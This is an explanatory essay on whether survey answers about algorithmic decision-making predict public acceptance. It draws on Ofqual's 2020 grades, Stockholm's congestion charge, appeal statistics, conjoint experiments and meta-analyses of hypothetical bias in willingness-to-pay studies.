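# Do stated preferences about AI decision-making predict what people accept?

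## What is being predicted, and which behaviour shows it

Public bodies and companies use software to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which benefit claims to investigate and what grade a student receives. Before introducing such a system, they often survey or consult the public and treat the answers as a guide to what people will accept. Researchers in transport, economics, public administration and computer science have studied how good a guide these answers are.

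England's 2020 exam grades are a well-known case in which stated preferences failed to predict what people accepted. The pandemic had closed schools, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, proposed to collect teachers' estimates of each student's grade and then adjust them statistically. *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (Ofqual, 2020) reports that in a public consultation in April, 89% of the 10,905 respondents who answered the question agreed with the aims of the adjustment. A level students received their adjusted grades on 13 August. Four days later, in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020), the regulator's chair apologised for "real anguish" and announced that students would receive the teachers' estimate wherever it was higher than the adjusted grade.

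Both of these things could happen without anyone lying or changing their mind. The respondents had agreed with a list of aims four months before any grades existed, while in August Ofqual faced the reaction of students and schools to particular grades. Whether stated views predict acceptance therefore depends on what counts as acceptance, which could be any of several quite different kinds of behaviour.

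### Asking before and looking after

In an algorithmic decision, a computer rule or statistical model wholly or largely determines what happens to a person, who is called the decision subject. For example, a bank's scoring formula might turn down a person's loan application. The rule can be a simple points table or a modern AI system.

A stated preference is what people say they would want, choose or support when asked. For example, a student might say on a survey that she would rather have a teacher than a program mark her essay. A revealed preference is the preference people show through their behaviour when they really have the choice. The same student might sign up for the program when her college offers both kinds of marking. Economists call the difference between hypothetical answers and real choices hypothetical bias.

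Many stated preferences about algorithms come from vignettes, short scenarios that respondents imagine and judge. For example, Karran, Charland and colleagues (2024) gave students, teachers and parents four scenarios about AI in education, varied the AI's agency, transparency, explainability and handling of private data, and followed each scenario with a questionnaire.

Transport researchers distinguish acceptability from acceptance. In *Towards defining a unified concept for the acceptability of Intelligent Transport Systems*, Vlassenroot, Brookhuis and colleagues (2010) studied a device that warns drivers who speed or physically holds them to the limit. They use "acceptability" for people's judgement of a measure before its introduction, when they have no experience of it, and "acceptance" for their attitudes and behaviour towards it afterwards. For example, a mother's opinion of a school-placement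 algorithm in the year before her city adopts it concerns acceptability, while what she thinks and does once it has sent her son to a school across town concerns acceptance.

The best-documented example of stated preferences differing from what people later accept is the Stockholm congestion charge, a fee for driving across the edge of the inner city. The comparison with algorithmic decisions is loose, because the charge sets a price and doesn't judge a person, but researchers surveyed residents before and after the city's 2006 trial. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010) found in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation* that acceptance after the trial was higher than acceptability before it. Eliasson (2014) used six surveys from 2004 to 2011 in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* to show that opinion moved from two-thirds against the charge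 to more than two-thirds in favour.

Studies of the charge disagree about why support for it rose. Schuitema and colleagues found that respondents saw more benefits and lower costs after the trial than they had expected. Eliasson found that beliefs about the charge's effects changed only a little over the years while support rose in every group, and he attributes much of the change to politicians and the public reframing the issue. The dispute matters for surveys because a good briefing might have brought people's advance answers closer to their later views if they had simply misjudged the effects, but no briefing would have done so if the whole issue took on a different meaning once the charge was ordinary. A gap between advance and later views is not inevitable. In one health study, people's judgements of an intervention before and after experiencing it correlated highly, which surprised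 the researchers.

Acceptance in this sense ranges from enthusiasm to resignation. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes social acceptance of a technology as the degree to which a community has "accepted – or merely tolerated" it. Toleration may be enough for a government that wants to know whether a system will survive, but not for one that wants to claim public backing.

Much of the research on AI measures people's intentions and reports them as acceptance. *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?* (Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2023) reviewed 60 studies, 50 of which relied on online surveys and questionnaires. Acceptance was measured as intention to use or adopt AI 26 times and as actual use only 7 times. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes, separates attitudes from behaviour, but its behavioural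 category includes intentions as well as real decisions to use AI. A finding about "behavioural acceptance" in this field may therefore describe only what people intended to do.

### Take-up and opting out

Take-up is the share of people who use a system, among those free to choose whether to use it. If an employer requires its staff to consult a program, their use of it is not evidence of take-up. Take-up is the closest of the measures to a revealed preference, and the one that shop and app owners watch.

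Use is still a misleading measure of acceptance, because some people use what they object to and others avoid what they approve of. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a person who rejects Amazon on ethical grounds but keeps using the website. They also point out that a bank's chatbot may present itself as an ordinary customer service agent, so that customers use AI without having decided to. Other people don't use an AI they would approve of because they don't need it or have never heard of it. It therefore helps to ask two questions where most surveys ask one. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), respondents judged separately whether a given use of AI should exist and whether they would use it themselves. A person without diabetes, for example, can want there to be an AI that advises diabetics and never use it. Measured use also depends on when one counts, since trying something once takes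 little effort and is weak evidence that a person will keep using it.

Take-up counts people who do nothing as refusing, while an opt-out rate counts them as accepting. Imagine 100 people, of whom 10 want an automated service, 10 object to it and 80 don't care enough to fill in a form. (The figures are invented.) Take-up is 10% if joining requires the form, but 90% stay in if leaving requires it, even though opinions are the same. An opt-out rate therefore gives at best a minimum for the number of objectors, and a poor one where the notice is obscure or the alternative is slower or worse. For example, someone who must wait three more weeks for a payment if they refuse an automated check has little real choice.

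Many algorithmic decisions give people no choice about whether to use the system. For example, citizens often never interact with the system a public body uses to decide about them, and they cannot opt out of it. Such systems have no take-up or opt-out rates, so the evidence has to come from what people do after the decision.

### Human review and appeal

Some organisations let people ask for a human to review an algorithm's decision. These requests are voluntary, but they mostly reflect who got an unfavourable decision, rather than the preference for a human that surveys measure. Approved applicants have no reason to ask for a review, so a strict algorithm will draw more requests than a lenient one, whatever people think of algorithms. People who don't know that a computer made the decision also can't object to it on that ground.

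The reasons people give for seeking review support this. Britain's main disability benefit, the Personal Independence Payment, has an internal review called mandatory reconsideration. In research by the Department for Work and Pensions, as reported by the charity Disability Rights UK, 51% of requests came from claimants who felt that the assessment was unfair and had disregarded their evidence. That complaint is about how the case was handled, and a claimant could make it about either a human assessor or a program.

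An appeal goes further, because the person formally contests the decision before the same body or an independent one. Low appeal rates are a questionable sign of satisfaction, but officials like to cite them as one, partly because they are easy to collect.

Counting successful appeals can understate how often a decision rule is wrong. In an invented example, an office uses a computer rule to issue 20,000 charges in a year, and 1,000 of them are mistaken. Only 50 people appeal, all of them wrongly charged, and all 50 win. The office sees 50 upheld appeals in 20,000 cases and concludes that its rule is wrong once in 400 charges, when the true rate is one in 20.

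Of the 950 who said nothing, some agree with the charge, perhaps because they trust the computer. Some don't know that it is wrong, or that they can appeal. Others are afraid that a dispute will bring more scrutiny or a bigger bill, or don't have the time. If interviewers found that 150 agreed, 400 did not know, 200 were afraid and 200 had no time, then 15% of those wrongly charged accepted the decision in the sense of agreeing with it. If the counts were instead 800, 50, 50 and 50, the share would be 80%. The office's records would be the same in both cases. Even the 50 appeals reveal little about what those people think of the system, because a person can think a rule is sound in general and still dispute one result.

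Real figures show a similar pattern. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers Americans who buy health insurance through the federal marketplace. Their insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals within their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, which is under 1%. The low appeal rate doesn't show that patients are content, since two-thirds of insured adults in a January 2026 poll called delays and denials a major problem. Some patients don't appeal because they don't know they can. In an earlier survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or an independent expert, and 51% were unsure. Others surely see no reason to appeal. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information,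 and few people would fight over those. KFF's data don't show how many denials went unappealed for each reason.

The British benefits research gets closer, because the department asked claimants why they stopped. Among those whose award did not change at reconsideration and who went no further, 37% said their main reason was that an appeal would be too stressful, the most common answer. Disability Rights UK also cites ill health and lack of faith in the outcome, and says the findings refute the idea that most claimants are content. The procedure adds to the number who drop out, because claimants who fail at reconsideration have to apply again to reach the tribunal. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, treats that second application as a deterrent in itself.

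The number of appeals also depends on the grounds allowed. For the 2020 grades, Ofqual proposed to allow appeals only where a school had submitted wrong data or an exam board had made a mistake in calculating, assigning or communicating a grade. A student would not have been able to appeal on the ground that the whole method was unjust.

### Compliance

Compliance means doing what a decision requires, whether or not one approves of it. A driver pays a fine, a claimant attends an interview, and a worker takes the route a scheduling program assigns. When refusing is penalised or impossible, compliance is almost no evidence of what people think of the decision.

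In a Dutch trial that Vlassenroot and colleagues describe, speed-limiting devices were mandatory and drivers could not exceed the limit at all. Everyone therefore complied, and the researchers had to ask drivers what they thought of the system. In Stockholm, drivers could still cross the charging boundary if they paid. Traffic across it dropped as soon as the trial began and settled about 22% below its level of the year before, while public attitudes improved only gradually over the following months and years. Respondents reported much less change than the traffic counts showed. Eliasson estimates that they did not notice about three-quarters of the fall in car trips, so that fall is hardly evidence that they approved of the charge.

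That finding is also a reason for researchers to measure compliance from logs rather than by asking people whether they comply. Vlassenroot and colleagues cite another trial of speed devices in which drivers' own reports of their speeding accounted for 28% of the variance in the speeding that the equipment logged.

Failure to comply is just as hard to interpret, because someone who doesn't pay after getting an automated debt notice may be defying it or may have no money.

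### Protest, litigation and votes

People with no way to refuse a decision can still march, complain to the press or sue. These acts take time, money and nerve, so each one is strong evidence about the person who does it but weak evidence about everybody else. The number of people who act also depends on organisation as much as anger. Something similar happened on a small scale in Ofqual's consultation, where more than 70 identical responses came from people associated with a single school, all worried about how the adjustment would treat schools with a short record. Ofqual noted that these responses distorted the scale of the issue.

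Litigation is an even odder measure of acceptance, because one claimant can be enough. Courts rule on whether a system is lawful, so they may stop one that most people tolerate or uphold one that most people loathe. Lawsuits can also come very late. Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, Robodebt, had been sending out notices for years before its class action. An official who worries about whether a system will last, though, may want above all to forecast the chance of a successful lawsuit, and a survey of the general public is a strange way to do that.

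Everyone eligible can vote, voting takes little effort, and the result can be binding, but abstainers may be indifferent or may dislike both options. What a vote measures also depends on its timing. According to University of Aberdeen's *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period*, Edinburgh in 2005 and Manchester in 2008 held referendums on congestion charges without a trial, and over 70% voted against in both cities. Stockholm held its referendum after a trial, and 53% voted to keep the charge. The policies were similar, but the first two votes measured acceptability before people had experienced the charge, while Stockholm's measured acceptance afterwards. Stockholm would very likely have rejected the charge had it voted a year earlier, when opponents were confident of winning.

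It also matters who holds the vote. Some municipalities around Stockholm held their own non-binding referendums, and across all the ballots in the region, a majority opposed the charge. Eliasson explains that this total is worthless because only municipalities with liberal or conservative majorities, and with polls that already showed opposition, chose to hold a vote.

### What a forecast has to name

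No event could disprove the claim that "the public will accept automated parking fines", because "accept" is undefined. Someone defending it could cite the payments if drivers pay, the lack of appeals if few of them appeal, or the next election if some of them sue. "Fewer than one in ten drivers who receive an automated fine in the first year will contest it" is a forecast that can be checked. A survey designer can ask drivers a matching question beforehand and later compare their answers with the count. However, the number of contested fines doesn't measure what drivers think of them. If the city wants to know that, it needs a forecast about another measure, such as the share of fined drivers who would vote to keep the system after a year.

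The second forecast specifies who will act as well as what they will do, and surveys about algorithms often ask the wrong people. Most people in a national sample will never be subject to the system's decisions. Their approval of a program that detects welfare fraud can stay high for years while the few people it wrongly accuses go to court. Consultations draw on a different group, the people who choose to reply. Of the 12,623 who completed Ofqual's consultation, 4,325 were parents or carers, 3,849 were teachers answering for themselves, and 943 were students in year 11 or above, who needed the grades to move on. Ofqual cautioned that the responses were not necessarily representative of the general public or any specific group.

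A larger student sample would have been of limited help. The reactions that mattered most in August came from students whose adjusted grades were below their teachers' estimates, and in April nobody, including those students, knew who they would be.

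## Read what survey experiments say about decisions by algorithm

Respondents to Ofqual's consultation could agree with every aim on the list without giving any up. Many researchers who study opinion on algorithms avoid this problem with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options that each mix good and bad features.

### How a conjoint experiment works

The respondent sees a table comparing two proposals. Each row is a feature, such as cost, and a computer fills in the cells at random. The respondent picks one proposal and then gets a new pair. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), for example, one row showed whether the AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or only made suggestions to a human. Other rows covered whether applicants got an explanation and how many qualified people the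 process wrongly rejected.

Because chance sets every feature, proposals with human review are on average as cheap and as accurate as proposals without it. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of human review by comparing how often people choose each kind. They call the difference the average marginal component effect:

effect of human review = P(chosen, given review) − P(chosen, given no review)

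Suppose a city asks 1,000 residents about software for granting parking permits, and each resident chooses one proposal from each of five pairs. (All figures are invented.) That makes 10,000 proposals, half of them with human review. Residents choose 56% of the proposals with review (2,800 of 5,000) and 44% of those without it (2,200 of 5,000), so the effect of human review is 12 percentage points.

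Residents had to pick one proposal from each pair, so the two percentages must average 50%. The 56% therefore doesn't measure how many people would accept either kind of system. The split could be 56 to 44 in a city where 90% of people would happily live with any of the proposals, or in one where 90% loathe them all.

The result also does not mean that 56% of residents want human review. In half of the pairs, both proposals had review or neither did, which pulls the figures towards 50%. In the 1,250 pairs where both had it, residents had to choose a proposal with review. In the 2,500 pairs where only one had it, they chose that proposal 1,550 times, or 62% of the time.

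Even that 62% is a share of choices, not of people. It would arise if 24 of every 100 residents always chose review and the other 76 ignored it, picking it half the time. It would also arise if 40 always chose review and the other 60 leaned against it, picking it 22 times out of 60. In the second case, a majority would prefer to do without review, yet the effect would still be 12 points in its favour.

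### Visas and parking permits in Britain

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 members of a UK online panel in December 2019. Respondents compared five pairs of systems for deciding on work visas, then five for residents' parking permits. The researchers randomly assigned half the respondents to parking permits based on where the applicant lived, which left officials little discretion, and the other half to permits based on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot. The table gives the main effects in percentage points.

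| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions correct, instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100 per application, instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost of £1,000 per application, instead of £10 | −20 | not asked | not asked |
| No appeal, instead of a possible appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |
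| Humans make 75% of the decision, instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Horvath and colleagues conclude that cost and accuracy influenced people more than human involvement did. They expected people to be more forgiving of an expensive or inaccurate system when humans had a larger share in the decisions, but found little evidence of this. They report that respondents preferred to cap the human share at 25% where officials had much discretion. That finding is shaky because the 4-point effect passes only the loosest of the usual significance thresholds.

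The ranking of features depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose. If the most expensive visa system had cost £20, cost would probably have looked unimportant. The human share is also hard to picture, since few people could say what it means for an official to make 25% of a decision, and even the description with the lowest human share had an administrator processing the application. An appeal is easier to imagine, and in every column its effect was at least twice that of the largest human share.

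The study defines acceptance as agreement that using AI is appropriate for the service. But every system offered used AI, so respondents who opposed any use of algorithms in visa applications still had to pick one. The design can therefore measure which AI system people prefer, but not whether they think using AI is appropriate.

### Policing and skin cancer in Germany

In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, a German team (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) offered participants two algorithms at a time, along with the option of using neither. The first study had about 600 participants and concerned software that predicts burglaries. The second had 2,661 and added software that predicts skin cancer.

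The algorithms differed in four ways. The people affected by the algorithm either had no say in its design, gave their opinions, or were asked for consent. Either only the developer knew how it worked, the organisation using it knew too, or independent experts tested it thoroughly. Running it cost each household 6, 12 or 18 euros a year. Effectiveness was the true positive rate, the share of all burglaries or cancers that the algorithm caught.

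The researchers estimated from the choices how much each feature adds to an option's score. Their model assumes that people choose an option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. In the first study, catching one more burglary in 100 added about 0.15. If one algorithm caught five more burglaries in 100 than another but was otherwise identical, its score would be 0.75 higher, and people would choose it about twice as often. Letting the police see how the algorithm works added as much to the score as catching 4.5 more burglaries in 100.

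Across both studies, testing by independent experts was worth 4 to 6 points. People valued it no more than the organisation in charge understanding its own software, even though independent testing is a much stronger safeguard. König and colleagues conclude that citizens will give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness and are unlikely to press for accountable algorithms. An earlier American conjoint experiment, *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2018), similarly found that several concerns common among scholars mattered little to the public.

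It is debatable whether the gains are small. The burglary software caught 5, 10 or 15% of burglaries, so four more percentage points would nearly double the number caught at the 5% level. For cancer software that already catches 85% of cases, six more points would cut missed cases from 15 in 100 to 9. A patient might reasonably give up a good deal of transparency for that.

The description also left out false alarms. To keep the task simple, the researchers gave only the share of real cases that an algorithm catches, which software can raise by flagging more streets. People on wrongly flagged streets then get extra police attention for no reason. Respondents saw the benefit of a more sensitive algorithm but not this burden on others, so they probably gave effectiveness more weight than they otherwise would have.

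Offering people the option of using no algorithm may not reliably measure their level of support. In the first study, people preferred no algorithm to one that caught 5% of burglaries with no transparency and no outside involvement, but they preferred the algorithm once it caught 10%. In the second study, some participants saw only algorithms that caught 5 to 15% of cases, and others saw only algorithms that caught 85 to 95%. The first group was no more inclined to reject the algorithms, even though those in the skin cancer version missed at least 85 of every 100 cancers.

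König and colleagues infer that people have no fixed standard for what is good enough and judge each algorithm against the others in the survey. The refusal rate in such a survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people would refuse the real system, which they would see without worse alternatives to compare it with.

### Explanations, notice and hearings

American respondents cared more about procedure. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) had 1,213 US adults each rate the acceptability, fairness and efficiency of five proposals for a government algorithm, with nine features set at random. Explanations of decisions, notice, the option of a hearing and human involvement all made proposals more acceptable. Accuracy mattered most for ratings of efficiency, and policy area mattered most for ratings of acceptability and fairness.

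The researchers asked different questions, which may be why this result seems to contradict the British and German ones. Someone choosing between two systems may pick the more accurate one, but if asked whether a system is acceptable, she may think first of how it would treat her if it got her case wrong. The results also agree more than the headlines suggest, because people in both countries wanted a way to contest decisions, through an appeal in Horvath and colleagues' study and a hearing in Haim and Yogev's.

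Respondents' own beliefs also affect how they read the table of features. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* controlled for how well the human or the algorithm performed, and people still leaned towards humans. Most of that lean came from a subset who expected humans to do better in the real world, while a comparable group expected algorithms to do better. So when a survey states that a program is 99% accurate, some respondents are in effect judging a program they expect to be less accurate.

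### AI regulation in seven countries

The largest of these experiments concerns rules for AI, not decisions about individuals. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents judged nine pairs of regulatory proposals, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

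Aiming at safety made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win than aiming at innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. The software never paired identical proposals, so both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. The arithmetic from the parking example implies that safety won about 60% of the pairs in which one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation.

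Respondents preferred safety in all three areas of use and in every country, though in China the preference was not statistically significant. Other preferences varied more by area and country. Respondents clearly favoured government over company rules for policing and warfare but not for the workplace. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

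Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. Most people would therefore support regulation that promotes innovation, and the 44% or so for innovation in the choice task reflects a preference for the alternative rather than opposition.

### Using the weights

Results like these are a reasonable guide for someone who has already decided to build a system and must choose its features. For example, if a council is going to automate its parking permits and can afford one improvement, the British figures suggest that it should offer an appeal rather than give officials a larger share of each decision. A system lost 11 or 12 points when it had no appeal, and gained 1 to 3 when officials had a larger share.

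The council can't use the same figures to predict how many residents will object after the launch. Lundgren and Tallberg may be right to suggest that regulation emphasising safety, government authority and international coordination is more likely to last politically, but their design can't establish this because respondents compared outlines on a screen and did not live under any of the rules.

Conjoint experiments are least informative about the people who lose by a decision. If an algorithm decides 5,000 permit applications a year, it gets 1,000 wrong at 80% accuracy and 50 wrong at 99%. In the British survey, respondents were 11 to 18 points more likely to choose a system with the higher accuracy. But the 50 people who still get a wrong result have little reason to value the 4,950 correct ones, and they are the most likely to complain, appeal or call a newspaper.

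König and colleagues raise this point against their own findings, writing that people harmed by an algorithm probably care more about transparency. They suggest testing descriptions that stress losses rather than gains. Recruiting respondents from the affected group, as the hiring study did with job seekers, helps a little, but a job seeker comparing two hiring processes has not just been turned down by either. Surveys of benefit claimants, and experiments in which an algorithm makes real decisions affecting the participants, come closer to showing how people react to an unfavorable decision.

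### Polls, wording and the kind of decision

Ordinary polls measure the level of support, which a forced choice does not. In Ipsos' *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services*, 52% of Britons wanted the National Health Service to keep human-led triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, while 38% supported using AI to speed it up. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low survey warns* (2025) reports a British survey in which 46% thought public support should matter more than saving money in decisions to deploy AI, and 18% thought the reverse.

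Stated support for decisions by algorithm varies greatly with the question. For *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (2024), Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues gave 17,000 people in 16 wealthy countries eight reasons for governments to use algorithms, such as making better use of public money, and no reasons against. Overall, 55.6% of respondents supported a majority of the reasons, from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. The paper also describes a 2019 poll in several European countries that made people choose between two statements. Only 16% preferred algorithms to judge them, while 64% chose the statement that they "feel uneasy if computers make decisions about me" and prefer humans.

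In a British experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had about 1,200 people read vignettes on tax, welfare and bail. Some vignettes described officials doing the work, and others described AI doing it with tangible benefits. The AI version raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. Other respondents read the same benefits plus a paragraph on one risk: that the state would come to depend on AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Each of these risk paragraphs lowered trust below its level for human officials, and between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read one wanted less AI in government.

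Wuttke and colleagues expect people to learn about the problems described in the risk paragraphs as the use of AI spreads, so that early approval gives way to distrust. In Stockholm, by contrast, opinion of the congestion charge became more favorable once it was in place. The experiment can't settle which pattern a given AI system will follow, because participants spent only half a minute or so reading about the risks, but it shows that support measured before the risks become known may not last.

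British polls from 2026 differ in the same way. Knowles (2026) reports in *Public backs AI in services, but demands strong rules* that 47% of 2,000 UK residents believed AI would improve services. The company ICS.AI commissioned that research. Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests* covers polling for the consultancy Deloitte and the think tank Re:State, in which more people saw risks than benefits. Both results can be right, because a person can expect services to improve and still worry more about what goes wrong.

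The kind of decision matters as much as the wording. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the way AI was used influenced people's choices more than its risks or benefits. People were particularly positive about AI that detects cancer or identifies people in need of financial support, and averse to AI that marks homework or assesses whether a borrower will fail to repay. According to Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition*, people are uncomfortable with AI assessing welfare benefits or marking exams without human oversight. The same program could both find people who need money and assess their claims, so support for it might depend on which task a pollster mentions.

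The weight people give to a feature seems to vary less between settings than the level of support does. König and colleagues found nearly the same weights for burglary and skin cancer software. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* reports that four performance measures had the same relative importance whether a human or an algorithm decided. There are exceptions, such as the preference for government rules, which disappeared in the workplace. Still, an official borrowing results from another policy area can rely more on the weights than on the levels of support.

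Many people who answer polls about these systems have never heard of them. Mark Say (2025), in *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*, reports on a survey of 3,513 UK residents in which 90% knew of facial recognition in policing but only 18% knew that AI is used for welfare benefits, so the other 82% had to form a view on the spot. Opinions can look quite different when people consider one real tool. Think Digital Partners describes workshops on Magic Notes, software that writes up social workers' meetings, after which 74% of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. However, Magic Notes makes no decisions about anyone, and the comparison favoured it because only 13% of the participants were satisfied with existing social care.

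*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies from 2011 to 2025, also found that attitudes depend on context. In public administration, for example, people's trust in AI depends on their trust in the institution that uses it. Of two American studies from 2020 on medical diagnosis, one found nearly equal trust in AI and doctors, and the other found a clear preference for doctors. Nearly 60% of the 251 studies relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments, and none of the methods the review lists involves observing what people do with a system in use. That may matter, because in one German study in the review, detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again.

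### Who is answering

Most of these experiments rely on online panels, whose members answer many surveys, usually for a small reward. Some members don't read the questions. Horvath and colleagues included three attention checks, such as an instruction to ignore the question and tick two named websites. Of their 2,143 respondents, 1,987 passed at least one check but only 479 passed all three. Results among the careful respondents were similar, though less precise.

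In the seven-country experiment, about 39% of people failed a demanding check, from 28.5% in South Africa to 52.6% in India. People also chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, nearly 12 points more often than the second, so a proposal's position mattered about as much as whether it aimed at safety or innovation. This doesn't bias the estimates, because the computer put each feature first equally often, but it suggests that many people chose without much thought.

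Careless answers usually shrink measured effects. If everyone who failed the check had clicked at random, the 12-point effect would have come entirely from the 61% who passed, and the effect among them would have been close to 20 points. Lundgren and Tallberg found an effect only slightly larger than 12 points among those who passed, so most people who failed must have been weighing the proposals to some extent, which is mildly reassuring.

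Weighting can't fully correct for a sample that includes too few people from some groups. Only 3% of the British respondents in that experiment had a low level of education, so the survey company weighted some of them heavily, and one British answer could count about 16 times. Unweighted results were similar, but a national panel with so few of these people is poor evidence of how they would react to a system that affects them in particular.

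AI-generated answers are a newer problem. Horvath and colleagues collected their data in 2019, when no chatbot could plausibly have filled in the survey. By December 2025, a panel member could have used one to answer. Lundgren and Tallberg's check told people to ignore what looked like a question about news sources and tick "Radio" and "TikTok", which catches people who skim but not software that reads every word. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, 1,198 of 1,201 participants passed at least one of two checks, and about 99% could name the policy area they had just read about, results that either careful people or software would produce.

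Some researchers are deliberately using AI in place of human respondents. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) evaluates whether AI agents can replace human participants in conjoint experiments, and the problem named in its title is bias. This bias is worse for a conjoint experiment than carelessness. People who click at random pull every effect towards zero, whereas a language model that consistently favours, say, human oversight would add to that feature's effect, and randomising the proposals would not remove the bias.

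## Measure how far hypothetical answers miss real choices

People answering a survey can choose the £1,000 visa system over the £10 one without paying either fee. Economists have studied how reliable such answers are since 1972, when Peter Bohm compared hypothetical payments with actual ones. This matters to governments because they use surveys to value things nobody sells, such as a clean lake.

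Economists usually measure hypothetical bias as a ratio:

hypothetical bias ratio = stated willingness to pay ÷ actual willingness to pay

In an invented example, visitors to a nature reserve say they would pay $27 for a yearly pass, while similar visitors who are offered the pass for real pay $20. The ratio of stated to real payment is 27 ÷ 20 = 1.35, and a ratio of 1 would mean no bias. An official who has only the survey can estimate the real payment by dividing the stated one by the ratio. If 1.35 is the right ratio for passes, a stated $27 implies a real $20. If the right ratio is 3, it implies $9, and a reserve that has budgeted for $20 will fall short.

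### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers have pooled comparisons of hypothetical and real choices many times. List and Gallet's 2001 review is a common source for the claim that people overstate what they would pay threefold. Murphy, Allen and colleagues found a much lower figure in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019) found a high one in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review for health economics. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) reanalysed 462 comparisons in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covers only things people buy in shops.

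| Review | Studies | Comparisons | Simple average ratio | Median or pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | about 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 (median) |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers | 159 | 3.2 | 1.79 (pooled) |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 (median) |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | – | 1.21 (pooled) |

Much of the disagreement is about which average to use. The 83 ratios in Murphy and colleagues' data run from 0.76 to 25.08. The ten largest average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54, so hardly any study is close to the overall mean of 2.60. About 70% of the ratios are below 2. Similarly, Kanya and colleagues' figure drops from 3.2 to 1.79 because the pooled estimate gives imprecise studies less weight. The two medians, 1.35 and 1.41, are close even though one dataset is more than five times as large as the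 other.

A few unusual studies can also strongly affect a mean. In a 2003 working paper with the same title, Murphy and colleagues rechecked List and Gallet's data and found 16 apparent coding errors, which had little effect. Two observations had a larger effect, with ratios of 28.20 and 25.79, both from one study of how much money people would demand in compensation. If the threefold figure is a simple average of the 58 observations, those two contribute about 0.93 of the 3 (54 ÷ 58). That study used an open question for the hypothetical amounts and an auction for the real ones, so its ratios mix the effect of real money with the effect of a different procedure. Murphy and colleagues included only studies that used the same procedure for both and reported what people would pay in money, which left 28 of the 59 they had found.

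The reviews also mix surveys that took precautions against the bias with surveys that didn't. Atozou and colleagues separate them. The median ratio was 1.08 and the average 1.42 in surveys that took precautions, compared with a median of 1.58 and an average of 2.52 in surveys that didn't. Ordinary opinion polls take no such precautions, so the figures for surveys without them are the fairer comparison.

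Murphy and colleagues' firmest finding is that the ratio of stated to real value grows with the amount stated, and Schmidt and Bijmolt likewise found more bias for higher-valued products. Murphy and colleagues estimate almost no bias at $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. On those estimates the visitors' $27 is worth about $15 rather than $20, but another regression in the same article puts the real value behind a stated $26.55 at only $10.24. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because overstating itself raises the stated amount. I would not expect any of these numbers to correct a single survey's answer to within a few dollars.

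Nearly every other proposed cause is in dispute. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, selected 131 studies from more than 500 and found more bias for public goods, such as a park, than for private ones. A 2017 review by Foster and Burrows found more for private goods, and Atozou and colleagues found no significant difference. Murphy and colleagues found more bias in studies of students, but nearly all of those studies took place in group settings, so they couldn't tell whether the students or the setting was responsible. Atozou and colleagues found no effect of using students. These results change with the choice of statistical model, and economists have no agreed theory for choosing the right one.

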